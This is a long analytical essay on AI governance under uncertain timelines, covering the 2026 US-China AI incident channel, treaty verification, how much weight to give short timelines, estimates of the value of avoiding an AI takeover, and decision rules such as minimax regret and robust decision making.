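The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but on a much smaller scale. On 20 September 2026, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the United States kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

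Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Institute for Security and Technology). But the next day the two governments said they would create a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

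Before the November meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

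Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The clearest result was on military use, where Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the United States had tightened its chip controls that same week, and that Bessent still thought American companies must keep their lead. As of early December, the two leaders were next due to meet in the middle of the month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

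The incident channel went from proposal to agreement in six days, so even rivals can agree on small measures quickly. But nothing the two sides have announced limits how fast anyone develops AI. Agreeing on a telephone line is also a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors approve American training runs. The talks are better evidence that both governments fear accidents than that either would accept a slowdown.

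### Inspection and trust

The agreement on military AI depends almost entirely on trust. A foreign inspector can't easily tell whether the humans in a command centre make the decisions or just approve whatever the AI recommends. Even if an inspector watched an exercise, the army could remove the humans in wartime by changing the software.

The incident channel needs less trust, because a country that has lost control of an AI usually benefits from telling others that it isn't attacking them. The channel still relies on governments to report accidents that embarrass them. A government might also suspect that a warning was an excuse for a deliberate attack.

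Limits on chips and large training runs can rely mostly on inspection. Cold War rivals accepted intrusive checks even though they didn't trust each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and, in some cases, X-ray the vehicles that left. The International Atomic Energy Agency now uses more than 1,400 cameras to help monitor nuclear facilities. Chips are in some ways easier to track from the start, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI.

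A ban on research falls somewhere between the two. Interviews and whistleblowers might expose a large secret project, but probably not a dozen people with a good idea. The ban is therefore the weakest part of the draft agreement, yet the compute limit depends on it because better algorithms can do more with the same compute. An agreement that covered only chips would be easier to enforce but would become less effective each year. It could still gain several years, which would matter much more to someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 than to someone who expects it in 2045.

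### The sceptics

A verified agreement that worked would answer Amodei's objection that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But if one country cheated, the agreement could make that danger worse, because the country that complied would have slowed down. Bessent's insistence on keeping the American lead suggests that the US government sees the problem similarly.

The record of arms control gives the sceptics a better argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea built them after leaving. If a single superintelligence anywhere could be comparable to a large nuclear war, as Scher and colleagues think, then an AI treaty only as successful as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a failure.

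They answer that enforcement must be correspondingly stronger, and that countries could disable a violator's chips. Such enforcement makes the agreement more credible but also more dangerous, because a government might attack a data centre on mistaken intelligence. A less ambitious treaty avoids the problem. If its purpose is to gain five years for safety research, a few small violations don't defeat it.

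Other critics deny that the danger justifies any such agreement. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismissed Plan A because they don't accept that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a treaty, so their case doesn't depend on extinction being inevitable. But someone who thinks the risk is far smaller would reasonably refuse to halt progress for decades.

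Monitoring computing power also raises a civil liberties objection, because computing power has many more harmless uses than enriched uranium and monitoring it reaches much further into ordinary business. *Open Problems* warns that some tools for checking chips could also give governments extensive control over them. Careful design could reduce this risk, for instance by having chip owners supply evidence themselves instead of giving a regulator remote access.

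### Signing early or waiting

A treaty can preserve the assumptions of the year it was written. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a device before 1967, and governments have never found a way to bring India into it. An AI treaty with a fixed compute threshold could become outdated in the same way.

The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty made early can be corrected later. It originally required countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, but within three years they had agreed to phase out those chemicals. The treaty also lets its members tighten existing limits without ratifying a new text.

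Waiting also changes each side's bargaining power. The United States and its allies can now offer China access to chips and chipmaking machines that China can't make itself, and the draft agreement uses that access as a reward for joining. The offer will be worth less once China has its own supply, which Grunewald thought might not happen until well into the 2030s. A stronger Chinese chip industry would also give inspectors more factories to monitor.

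A country with a large lead has little reason to accept limits. The SALT talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union was approaching parity with the United States in long-range missiles. China's progress could similarly make American leaders more willing to negotiate, though it also leaves them with less to offer. It is hard to know which effect will be stronger.

Suppose an agreement to limit training is worth 10 if governments sign it now and transformative AI comes within five years, but only 4 if AI comes later, because the agreement's definitions will be out of date. Waiting five years gets them nothing in the first case and a better agreement, worth 7, in the second. Signing now is then better if the probability of short timelines is above 3/13, or 23%. If there is only a 75% chance that an agreement will still be possible after five years, waiting is worth 5.25 in the second case, and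 the threshold drops to 11%. Ord's 20% is between these figures, so his advice would depend on how long he expected the opportunity to last.

An early agreement does some good whether timelines are short or long, so the timeline affects only when to sign it. For a broad treaty, the timeline mainly affects feasibility. Short timelines make the treaty more valuable but leave less time to negotiate it, while long timelines give governments a decade or more to develop inspections.

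The halt in the draft agreement comes closer to a recommendation that reverses with the timeline. It might prevent a catastrophe if superintelligence is three years away, but if superintelligence is forty years away, halting now would deprive people of better AI for decades when a later halt might be just as safe. Scher and colleagues dispute that waiting would be as safe, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous and because chips will be harder to track as they spread. Their argument is a good reason to register chips and train inspectors early, but governments can do both without stopping AI development at the same time.

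## Should planners give short timelines extra weight?

No government or charity has enough negotiators, inspectors and researchers to prepare fully for every timeline. Planners could divide them in proportion to each timeline's probability. But many people who work on AI safety think short timelines deserve more than that share, because one person's work may matter more if transformative AI comes soon. Kokotajlo raised the question in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020), as his forecasts shortened.

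A common rule is to weight each future by its probability times the difference one could make in it. Suppose a team gives short timelines a 30% probability and would have three times as much influence if they happened as it would under longer ones. The weights are 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for short timelines and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for longer ones. Short timelines should then get 0.9/1.6, or 56%, of the team's attention, even though the team thinks they are less likely. If the team had only twice the influence, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.7, and longer timelines should get more attention.

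This rule helps a planner decide where to look for good policies. It shouldn't change the break-even probability of a policy whose effects the planner has already estimated. The gain G in that calculation is the good the policy would do on short timelines, so it already includes any extra influence. Raising the probability as well would count the same advantage twice.

### Is influence greater if AI comes soon?

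The usual argument for giving short timelines extra weight is that fewer people will have worked on the problem if timelines are short, so each person matters more. Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, adds an argument from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that work on the near future is easier to target, because people know which companies are ahead, what methods they use and who governs the countries they are in. Many safety researchers also work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese company in the 2040s.

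Levin applies the rule to someone who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until 2036. Using rough estimates from Greenblatt, he divides the future by when people will make the most important decisions about AI, because some of those decisions will come years before or after any technical milestone.

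| Period | Share of important decisions | Relative influence | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

If influence were the same in every period, the job would score 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the adjusted weights, the job scores 87 and the degree about 60. Levin admits that his figures for influence may be completely wrong, since he adapted them from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. But the job scores higher even if influence before 2029 is only 1.2 times what it is in the next eight years, so his advice doesn't depend on it being three times as high.

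Another argument for short timelines is that an AI takeover is more likely if AI comes soon, so there is more risk to reduce. The strength of this argument depends on how high the risk is. Suppose some safety work improves the odds of avoiding a takeover by a tenth. If the chance of avoiding one is 50%, it rises by 2.4 percentage points. If the chance is 90%, it rises by 0.8 points, and if it is 5%, by only 0.5 points. So if the chance is 50% on short timelines and 90% on long ones, the work does about three times as much good on short timelines. If the chances are instead 5% and 50%, it does about five times as much good on long ones. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* accordingly lists low overall risk as a reason to concentrate on short timelines and very high risk as a reason to concentrate on long ones.

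More time also lets people accumulate money, staff and knowledge. In their Forethought note on this question, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor say that the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow twofold to sixfold. According to a footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the money committed to the movement roughly tripled between 2015 and 2021, even excluding funds from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed.

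Growth and neglect are partly the same consideration, which affects researchers and donors differently. If the field grows sixfold, one more researcher may add only about a sixth as much as before. A donor whose investments also grow sixfold would still supply the same share of the field's resources. Waiting therefore reduces the researcher's contribution more than the donor's.

### The value of avoiding a takeover

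MacAskill and Taylor think others have neglected how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a small group would then seize power anyway. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chances of avoiding four other kinds of failure if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each estimate assumes that the world has avoided a takeover and the failures listed above it.

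| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as a great war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
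| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

*The bottom row multiplies the estimates above it.*

Taylor's first row shows why the middle date has the lowest total risk. For 2027 she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, with a 50% risk that a tiny group would then take control. She gives the United States an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. By 2035 the risk of an American coup falls to 10% because AI advances more slowly and institutions are better prepared, but China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 30%, and it reaches 50% by 2045.

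On these figures, Taylor values the future 1.3 times as much if AI research is automated in 2035 instead of 2027, and MacAskill values it about 1.5 times as much. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would have to cut it by more than 1.3 points on the 2027 timeline to do more good there by Taylor's estimates, or more than about 1.5 points by MacAskill's. The note also gives the 2035 future as 1.93 times as valuable as the 2045 one for Taylor, but the ratio should be about 1.75, because her four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 listed.

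The estimates are weak evidence, as MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 future first. The low values for 2045 depend heavily on how much worse they think the future would be under Chinese leadership. Even so, reducing a risk is worth more when the future it protects is better, a general point that arguments based only on neglect leave out.

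### Different work, different timelines

The reasoning is different for work that isn't meant to prevent an AI takeover, such as preventing coups or improving public debate, because it matters mainly if humans stay in control. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% on short timelines and 85% on long ones. If the work would improve the future equally in either case once a takeover is avoided, it is worth about 1.4 times as much (0.85/0.6) on long timelines. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively advise people doing such work to plan for dates around 2045. Most of this advice rests on the higher chance of avoiding a takeover, since they are unsure whether people could improve the future more on one timeline than another.

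They favour planning for dates two to ten years away when the goal is to prevent a takeover. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should plan for the early end of that range, because skilled people will be the scarcest resource if AI comes soon. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, when new organisations have no time to train staff. Slower progress may also give funders a long period in which they can pay human-level AI systems to do safety research, and that workforce could grow much faster than a human one.

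Delaney draws a similar conclusion about careers. He thinks people in key government posts or at leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. He leans slightly towards short timelines overall and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is around the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, and probably in the early 2030s on Ord's. The rule is easy to use, but it again replaces a distribution with a single date. Delaney calls it very simplistic and says that in theory one should weigh an action's effects under every timeline.

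### Preparing too early or too late

Governments often hear a simpler argument, that they should plan around short timelines because preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues describe the consequences of each mistake. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody was ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvised rules. The harm would be severe, and it would be obvious who had failed to prepare. If it arrived in 2050 instead, a government that had started preparing in the 2020s would have paid early for technical staff and ways of testing AI, but these would have been useful anyway.

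On the other hand, money spent on a speculative danger can't go towards present problems. Badly designed rules can also stop people from using current AI for defence, such as protecting computer networks. These losses are spread over many people and years, so officials tend to undercount them.

The two sides are partly talking about different policies, since the case for preparing early is mostly about building expertise and the case against it is mostly about restrictions. Hiring people to test AI models too soon wastes some salaries, but restricting an industry too soon could do much more damage. The argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early is therefore a good reason for governments to learn about AI early, but a weaker one for early restrictions. The visibility of a harm doesn't change how bad it is, although it does affect whom voters blame.

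Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for measures that are useful on many timelines, but make an exception for security. They think policies on dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building a testing system too soon. This goes further than giving short timelines extra weight, since it treats them as certain. That is reasonable for testing, which is a small burden compared with the possible harm, but not for restrictions that would do serious damage if AI came late.

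### Do short timelines justify gambles?

Someone who expects AI soon may also accept more risk. In *AGI timelines in governance*, Campos (2022) was 75% confident that the best strategies would have more variable results if AGI came before 2030. People would have less time to compare options and couldn't wait for slow, safe plans to work. They should therefore commit earlier and accept a greater chance of harm and of missing the best option.

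A simple example supports the objection that such gambles look good only to people who are overconfident about the date. Suppose a cautious project does 2 units of good on any timeline, while a gamble does 10 units of good on short timelines and 4 units of harm on longer ones, perhaps by discrediting its supporters. The gamble has the higher expected value only if the probability of short timelines is above 6/14, or 43%. Its expected value is 8.6 if that probability is 90%, more than four times that of the cautious project, but 0.2 if it is 30%.

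Campos replied that only large funders can plan for the whole distribution of timelines, and that everyone else should pick a date. He wanted those funders to pay for some work that would matter mainly on long timelines, such as AI safety in China. He conceded that riskier strategies are not good advice for everyone, but thought people in AI governance were generally too cautious.

His best example is a funder who must decide whether to support a fairly good project now or wait a couple of years for better founders. Backing the project may waste money but is unlikely to harm anyone else, so a funder doesn't need to be overconfident to back it. Overconfidence is a much stronger objection to gambles that could damage the whole field. A small organisation can reasonably plan its own work around one date, but if it provokes a political backlash, everyone planning for a later date suffers too.

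Such gambles are also more likely when many groups can act alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups independently consider a harmful action and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Short timelines make this worse because the groups have less time to consult each other.

### Dividing the effort

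A community can cover several timelines even if each member concentrates on one. If every doubling of the people working on a timeline does the same amount of good, so that each new person adds less than the one before, the best division is proportional to the weights. With weights of 0.9 for short timelines and 0.7 for later ones, a community of 100 should assign about 56 people to short timelines and 44 to later ones.

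The best choice for the next recruit depends on what the others are already doing. If 80 of the 100 work on short timelines and 20 on later ones, the value of one more person is proportional to 0.9/80, or 0.011, on short timelines and 0.7/20, or 0.035, on later ones. The recruit would do about three times as much good by working on later timelines, despite their lower weight.

People disagree about how the AI safety community divides its effort across timelines. In January 2026, in the forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, Ord called its focus on early AI "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". By March, in his essay for Forethought, he was less certain, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. Levin doubts that the current division is far from what his own weights imply. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay argued that the community doesn't hedge well against early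 AI, because too few people try to delay AI and research on problems other than alignment usually assumes there will be plenty of time to use the results. Delaney suggests measuring how much effort goes to each timeline, which would help settle the disagreement.

The order of the work also matters. Suppose 100 people expect AI in either five or ten years. If it hasn't arrived after five, all of them can spend the next five years preparing for the later date. Both futures therefore get an equal 500 person-years of work only if everyone spends the first five years on the earlier date. This favours short timelines even if the two dates are equally likely and influence is the same in both.

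But some preparation for a later date can't wait, because establishing a research field or training people for senior government jobs takes years, and money can't always speed this up. Ord gives the example of AI governance. He hadn't heard of the field when he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found it, about ten years ago. It now has hundreds of practitioners. On Ord's forecast, a project that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early. He accepts that the current neglect of AI safety is another reason to prefer immediate work, and sometimes a stronger one.

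Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early transformative AI, while people who already specialise in AI safety may be neglecting projects that take longer. The two recommendations are consistent because the first few people to work on a neglected scenario add the most. Even at Ord's 20% probability of short timelines, threefold influence would give them a weight of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for all later timelines, or about 43% of the total. A government that assigns almost nobody to early transformative AI is far below that share.

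## How can one choose a policy without agreed probabilities?

Dividing effort between timelines and checking whether a policy passes its break-even probability both require an estimate of how likely each timeline is. A funder can rely on its own estimate. But a legislature may include members who put the probability of short timelines at 5% and others who put it at 80%, and they will probably still disagree when they have to vote.

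Researchers call this problem deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines it as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces are related, how probable different values of the key variables are, or how to value the outcomes. Disputes over AI policy involve all three, since people disagree about how quickly new capabilities change the economy, when advanced AI will arrive, and whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater danger.

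### Four decision rules

Suppose a government has to choose between three policies. Strict controls would limit chip exports, model releases and large training runs. Open diffusion would leave developers mostly free and encourage them to spread the technology. An adaptive policy would start with light rules and tighten them if dangerous AI seemed close. This table gives each policy an invented payoff on each timeline.

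| Policy | Short | Medium | Long | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 80 | 40 | −20 | −20 | 110 |
| Open diffusion | 0 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| Adaptive policy | 60 | 55 | 65 | 55 | 25 |

*Expected value*, the rule behind the break-even probability, weights each payoff by the probability of its timeline and adds the results. Someone who gives the three timelines probabilities of 20%, 35% and 45% gets 21 for strict controls, 58 for open diffusion and 60.5 for the adaptive policy. Someone who gives them 50%, 30% and 20% gets 48, 33 and 59.5 for the same policies. Both should choose the adaptive policy, although they disagree about which of the other two is better.

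The extent of this agreement is easier to see with the medium timeline left out. If p is the probability of short timelines, strict controls are worth 100p − 20, open diffusion is worth 90 − 90p, and the adaptive policy is worth 65 − 5p. The adaptive policy is best when p is between about 0.29 and 0.81, so anyone whose estimate is in that range can support it without settling on an exact number.

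The other rules don't use probabilities. *Maximin* picks the policy with the best worst payoff, again the adaptive policy, at 55. The rule is very cautious. A policy worth 54 on short timelines and 200 on the others would lose to the adaptive policy because its worst payoff is one unit lower. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative.

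*Minimax regret* compares each policy with the best one for the same future. The regret of policy j in future f is

regret(j, f) = (best payoff of any policy in f) − (payoff of j in f).

On long timelines the best payoff is 90, so strict controls have a regret of 90 − (−20) = 110. Their regret is 0 on short timelines and 15 on medium ones, so their largest is 110. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is the adaptive policy by a wide margin, at 25. Lempert and colleagues take the formula from the statistician Leonard Savage and think regret suits leaders who don't want their choices to look foolish in retrospect. They also use relative regret, which is the regret divided by the best payoff, because falling short by $100 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. The largest relative regrets here are 122% for strict controls, 100%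 for open diffusion and 28% for the adaptive policy, so the ranking stays the same.

*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for an option that is good enough. If the government wants a payoff of at least 50 on every timeline, only the adaptive policy qualifies. If it only wants to avoid net harm, open diffusion qualifies too, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

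Some decision-makers have less reason to be this cautious. Lempert and colleagues mention entrepreneurs, and leaders who believe their nation has been wronged, for whom failure means missing a rare chance to change their position. Such a government might judge each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. It would choose open diffusion if it put more than about 69% of the weight on the best payoff.

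### If the adaptive policy reacts too late

The adaptive policy does well under every decision rule because the example assumes that the government notices the danger and tightens regulation in time. If the government usually reacted too late, the policy might be worth only 20 on short timelines.

The adaptive policy still has the smallest maximum regret, at 60, compared with 80 for open diffusion and 110 for strict controls, and it is still the maximin choice. But its expected value is now 65 − 45p, which is the highest only when p is between about 0.56 and 0.59, and then by no more than about one unit. Someone who puts p at 0.2 should prefer open diffusion, which has an expected value of 72, compared with 56 for the adaptive policy. Someone who puts p at 0.8 should prefer strict controls, which have an expected value of 60, compared with 29 for the adaptive policy.

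So minimax regret can recommend a policy that almost nobody would choose based on their own forecast. Its recommendation is much easier to defend when a wide range of forecasts also supports it. In this example, whether they do depends mostly on how fast the government can act.

### How the list of options affects regret

A policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose an official adds a fourth option, government subsidies for the rapid deployment of AI everywhere, to the original table. Its payoff is −60 on short timelines, 40 on medium ones and 150 on long ones. Nobody using minimax regret would choose it, because its regret on short timelines is 140. But it raises the best payoff on long timelines from 90 to 150, which raises the adaptive policy's largest regret from 25 to 85. Open diffusion's largest regret is still 80, so an official using minimax regret would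 now choose open diffusion.

The adaptive policy and open diffusion would have the same effects as before. With minimax regret, a lobbyist could change the government's choice by proposing an extravagant alternative that has no chance of adoption. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, because each policy's score depends only on its own payoffs.

The choice also depends on which futures are listed. Suppose someone adds a future in which only early restrictions prevent a catastrophe, and strict controls are worth 1,000, the adaptive policy 600 and open diffusion 0. The largest regrets become 110 for strict controls, 400 for the adaptive policy and 1,000 for open diffusion. Strict controls therefore have the smallest maximum regret, even if everyone thinks this future has a one in a million chance.

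Savage himself warned, as Lempert and colleagues report, that the rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters, that people can manipulate it by misstating their views, and that it can be undemocratic, because an opinion counts equally whether one person or a thousand people hold it. He considered it a practical rule of thumb for groups that are vague about probabilities and can find a strategy whose largest loss everyone considers acceptably small. The adaptive policy with a regret of 25 might meet that condition, but a regret of 60 is harder to accept.

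Climate economists use minimax regret despite these faults, partly by limiting it to questions for which they have no good probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across several models of the climate and the economy. It averages over the uncertain parameters within each model and uses regret only to choose across models, because experts disagree about how likely each model is to be right. The most robust policy cuts emissions faster. Someone studying AI could similarly average over the growth of computing power, for which there are decades of data, and use regret for the dispute over whether present methods can lead to transformative AI.

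### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making for problems like these. Analysts using this method look for a policy that people with different assumptions can all accept, and use a computer to search for futures in which it would fail. Analysts usually try to agree on assumptions first and then calculate the best policy. For AI, Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend asking how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive.

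In an early example, published in 2000, David Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon.

The first step is *framing the choice*. Participants list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success they will use and the relationships that connect these. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy, both together and neither, judging each by its effect on economic output and on emissions in the middle of the century. The tax would rise every year but return to its original level in a recession, and the subsidy would end once the technology caught on or clearly failed.

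The analysts then *simulate many futures*, from hundreds to millions. Lempert and colleagues explain why with an example from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One predicted that businesses would communicate by electric transmissions, and another that three hours would be a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could have known whom to believe, but a plan that worked in all 74 predicted futures would have had a better chance than one built around a single prediction. Analysts should include some futures that seem far-fetched, because leaving out one that matters is a worse mistake than including an impossible one.

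Robalino and Lempert's model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how quickly new technologies become cheaper and how much damage climate change does. They used a program to search for combinations of inputs that were as different from one another as possible but still reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. The search produced 1,611 futures, whose mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

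Next, the analysts *find where each policy fails*. No policy and a subsidy alone consistently did worse than the other two options, so the choice was between a tax alone and a tax with a subsidy. The combination usually led to less regret, except in futures where companies adopted new technology easily or climate change did little damage.

The analysts can now use probabilities again to *compare trade-offs*. Robalino and Lempert drew a graph with the probability of serious obstacles to new technology on one axis and the probability of severe climate damage on the other, and marked which policy was better at each point. This extends the break-even calculation from one disputed probability to two. The combination was better over most of the graph and only slightly worse elsewhere. A politician could find their own opinion on the graph and see how far it would have to change before they should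 change their vote.

Finally, people *redesign the policy* to deal with the failures and test it again. In their 2003 study of economic growth and the environment, Lempert and colleagues found that no fixed strategy was robust, whether it stayed the course or made a crash effort. They tried setting an environmental milestone and adjusting policy to reach it, but found futures in which this also failed badly. They then added a "safety valve" that relaxed the milestone if reaching it became too expensive. They also looked for the futures in which this version did worst, and calculated how probable those futures would have to be to justify choosing another strategy.

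Robust decision making therefore doesn't guarantee a policy that works in every scenario, and the people involved still have to decide which failures they can accept. It also handles some of Savage's problems better than minimax regret does. The official who added the extravagant subsidy would have to defend it to the others, who would see that it changed the result only because of its payoff on long timelines. But the method has no formula to stop a group from choosing a bad list of policies or a model that omits something important.

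### Scenario discovery

With 30 uncertain inputs, a person can't easily see what a policy's failures have in common. *Scenario discovery* uses a computer to find out. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a quantitative method that defines a scenario as a set of futures in which a policy fails to meet its goals. In ordinary scenario planning, by contrast, experts first choose a few interesting stories and then ask how the policy would do in each.

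Benjamin Bryant and Lempert described a widely used version in 2010. An algorithm looks for simple limits on a few inputs that define a region with as many of the failures, and as few of the successes, as possible. Suppose an analyst simulates 1,000 futures and a policy fails in 200 of them. The algorithm finds a region of 180 futures that includes 150 of the failures. The region covers 75% of the failures, and the policy fails in 83% of the futures inside it. A more complicated description might capture the other 50 failures, but officials would find it harder to understand and use. Parker and colleagues tested scenarios defined this way in two experiments and found that users preferred more accurate ones.

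Suppose the adaptive policy's payoff on short timelines starts at 60 and falls by 5 for every month the government takes to react, reaching 20 after eight months. If a regret above 40 counts as failure, the method might show that the policy fails when timelines are short and the government takes more than four months to react. This is more useful to an official than a warning that the policy fails on short timelines, because the official can try to shorten the reaction time.

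If the government is equally likely to react in time and get 60 or react too late and get 20, the adaptive policy has the highest expected value when p is between 0.38 and 0.68. Passing emergency powers in advance would lower the payoff by 5 units on every timeline but ensure that the government always reacts in time. The payoffs would then be 55, 50 and 60, and the largest regret would be 30, half the largest regret when the government reacts too late. With this change, the adaptive policy would have the highest expected value when p is between 0.35 and 0.76, a wider range, so the choice would depend less on the forecast.

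People have used scenario discovery mostly for environmental problems. The reference page *scenario discovery* lists examples in climate adaptation, climate mitigation and water management. Analysts in those fields can test their models of rivers and energy markets against decades of records, but nobody has a model of transformative AI that can be tested this way.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory measures how far wrong a best estimate could be before a plan stops being good enough. Ben-Haim (2006), in *Info-Gap Decision Theory*, defines an info-gap as the difference between what a decision-maker knows and what they would need to know to make a well-founded decision.

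Suppose the best estimate of p is 0.3 and the government needs an expected value of at least 30. Open diffusion meets this requirement as long as p is no higher than 0.67. The adaptive policy that reacts too late meets it up to 0.78, so it tolerates a larger error in the estimate, even though its expected value at 0.3 is lower (51.5 compared with 63). Strict controls are worth only 10 at the best estimate, so they already fall short. But if the government needs at least 50, open diffusion is good enough up to 0.44 and the adaptive policy only up to 0.33. A higher requirement therefore weakens the case for choosing the safer adaptive policy over open diffusion.

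*Info-gap Theory of Decision* also considers whether a decision can take advantage of favourable surprises, which it calls the opportuneness question. If the government hoped for an expected value of 80, open diffusion could deliver it with p at 0.11 or less, but the late adaptive policy could not, because its highest value is 65.

*Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, written by a critic, objects that this kind of robustness is local and that the theory is maximin in disguise. The theory looks for the worst result within a given distance of the best estimate, so it is at least closely related to maximin. The objection about locality is more serious for AI timelines. If one forecaster's best estimate is 0.2 and another's is 0.8, measuring outwards from either estimate assumes part of what they disagree about. Info-gap theory is therefore more useful for testing a forecast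 that people broadly accept than for choosing between rival forecasts.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, would object that these rules only leave the probabilities implicit. If only short and long timelines are possible, a government that chooses the late adaptive policy over both alternatives acts as though p were in the narrow range between 0.56 and 0.59, even though it says it can't estimate p at all. If it really thinks p is about 0.2, it is giving up 16 units of expected value for no clear reason.

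Someone with no information could treat every future as equally likely. A reader of an Effective Altruism Forum series on deep uncertainty argued that this is nearly always better than refusing to give a number, although more research may be better still. But the best policy then depends on how one divides up the futures. Suppose an analyst is choosing between the late adaptive policy, open diffusion and strict controls, and splits long timelines into two categories with the same payoffs. If each of the four categories gets a 25% chance, open diffusion is best, with an expected payoff of 57.5. If the analyst splits short timelines instead, strict controls are best, at 45. Minimax regret leads to the same choice either way, because counting a future twice doesn't change the largest regret.

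Another reader thought a single number would often be unjustifiable and preferred ranges. An honest person might say that the evidence for and against short timelines is about evenly balanced, then learn of one more small piece of evidence in favour and still say the same. Their belief is better described as a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, than as exactly 0.5.

Using a range of estimates for p combines parts of both approaches. One can calculate how much lower each policy's expected value is than the best policy's at the lowest and highest credible estimates. With the late adaptive policy, the results are as follows.

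| Policy | Loss if p = 0.2 | Loss if p = 0.6 | Loss if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Open diffusion | 0 | 4 | 42 |
| Late adaptive policy | 16 | 2 | 31 |

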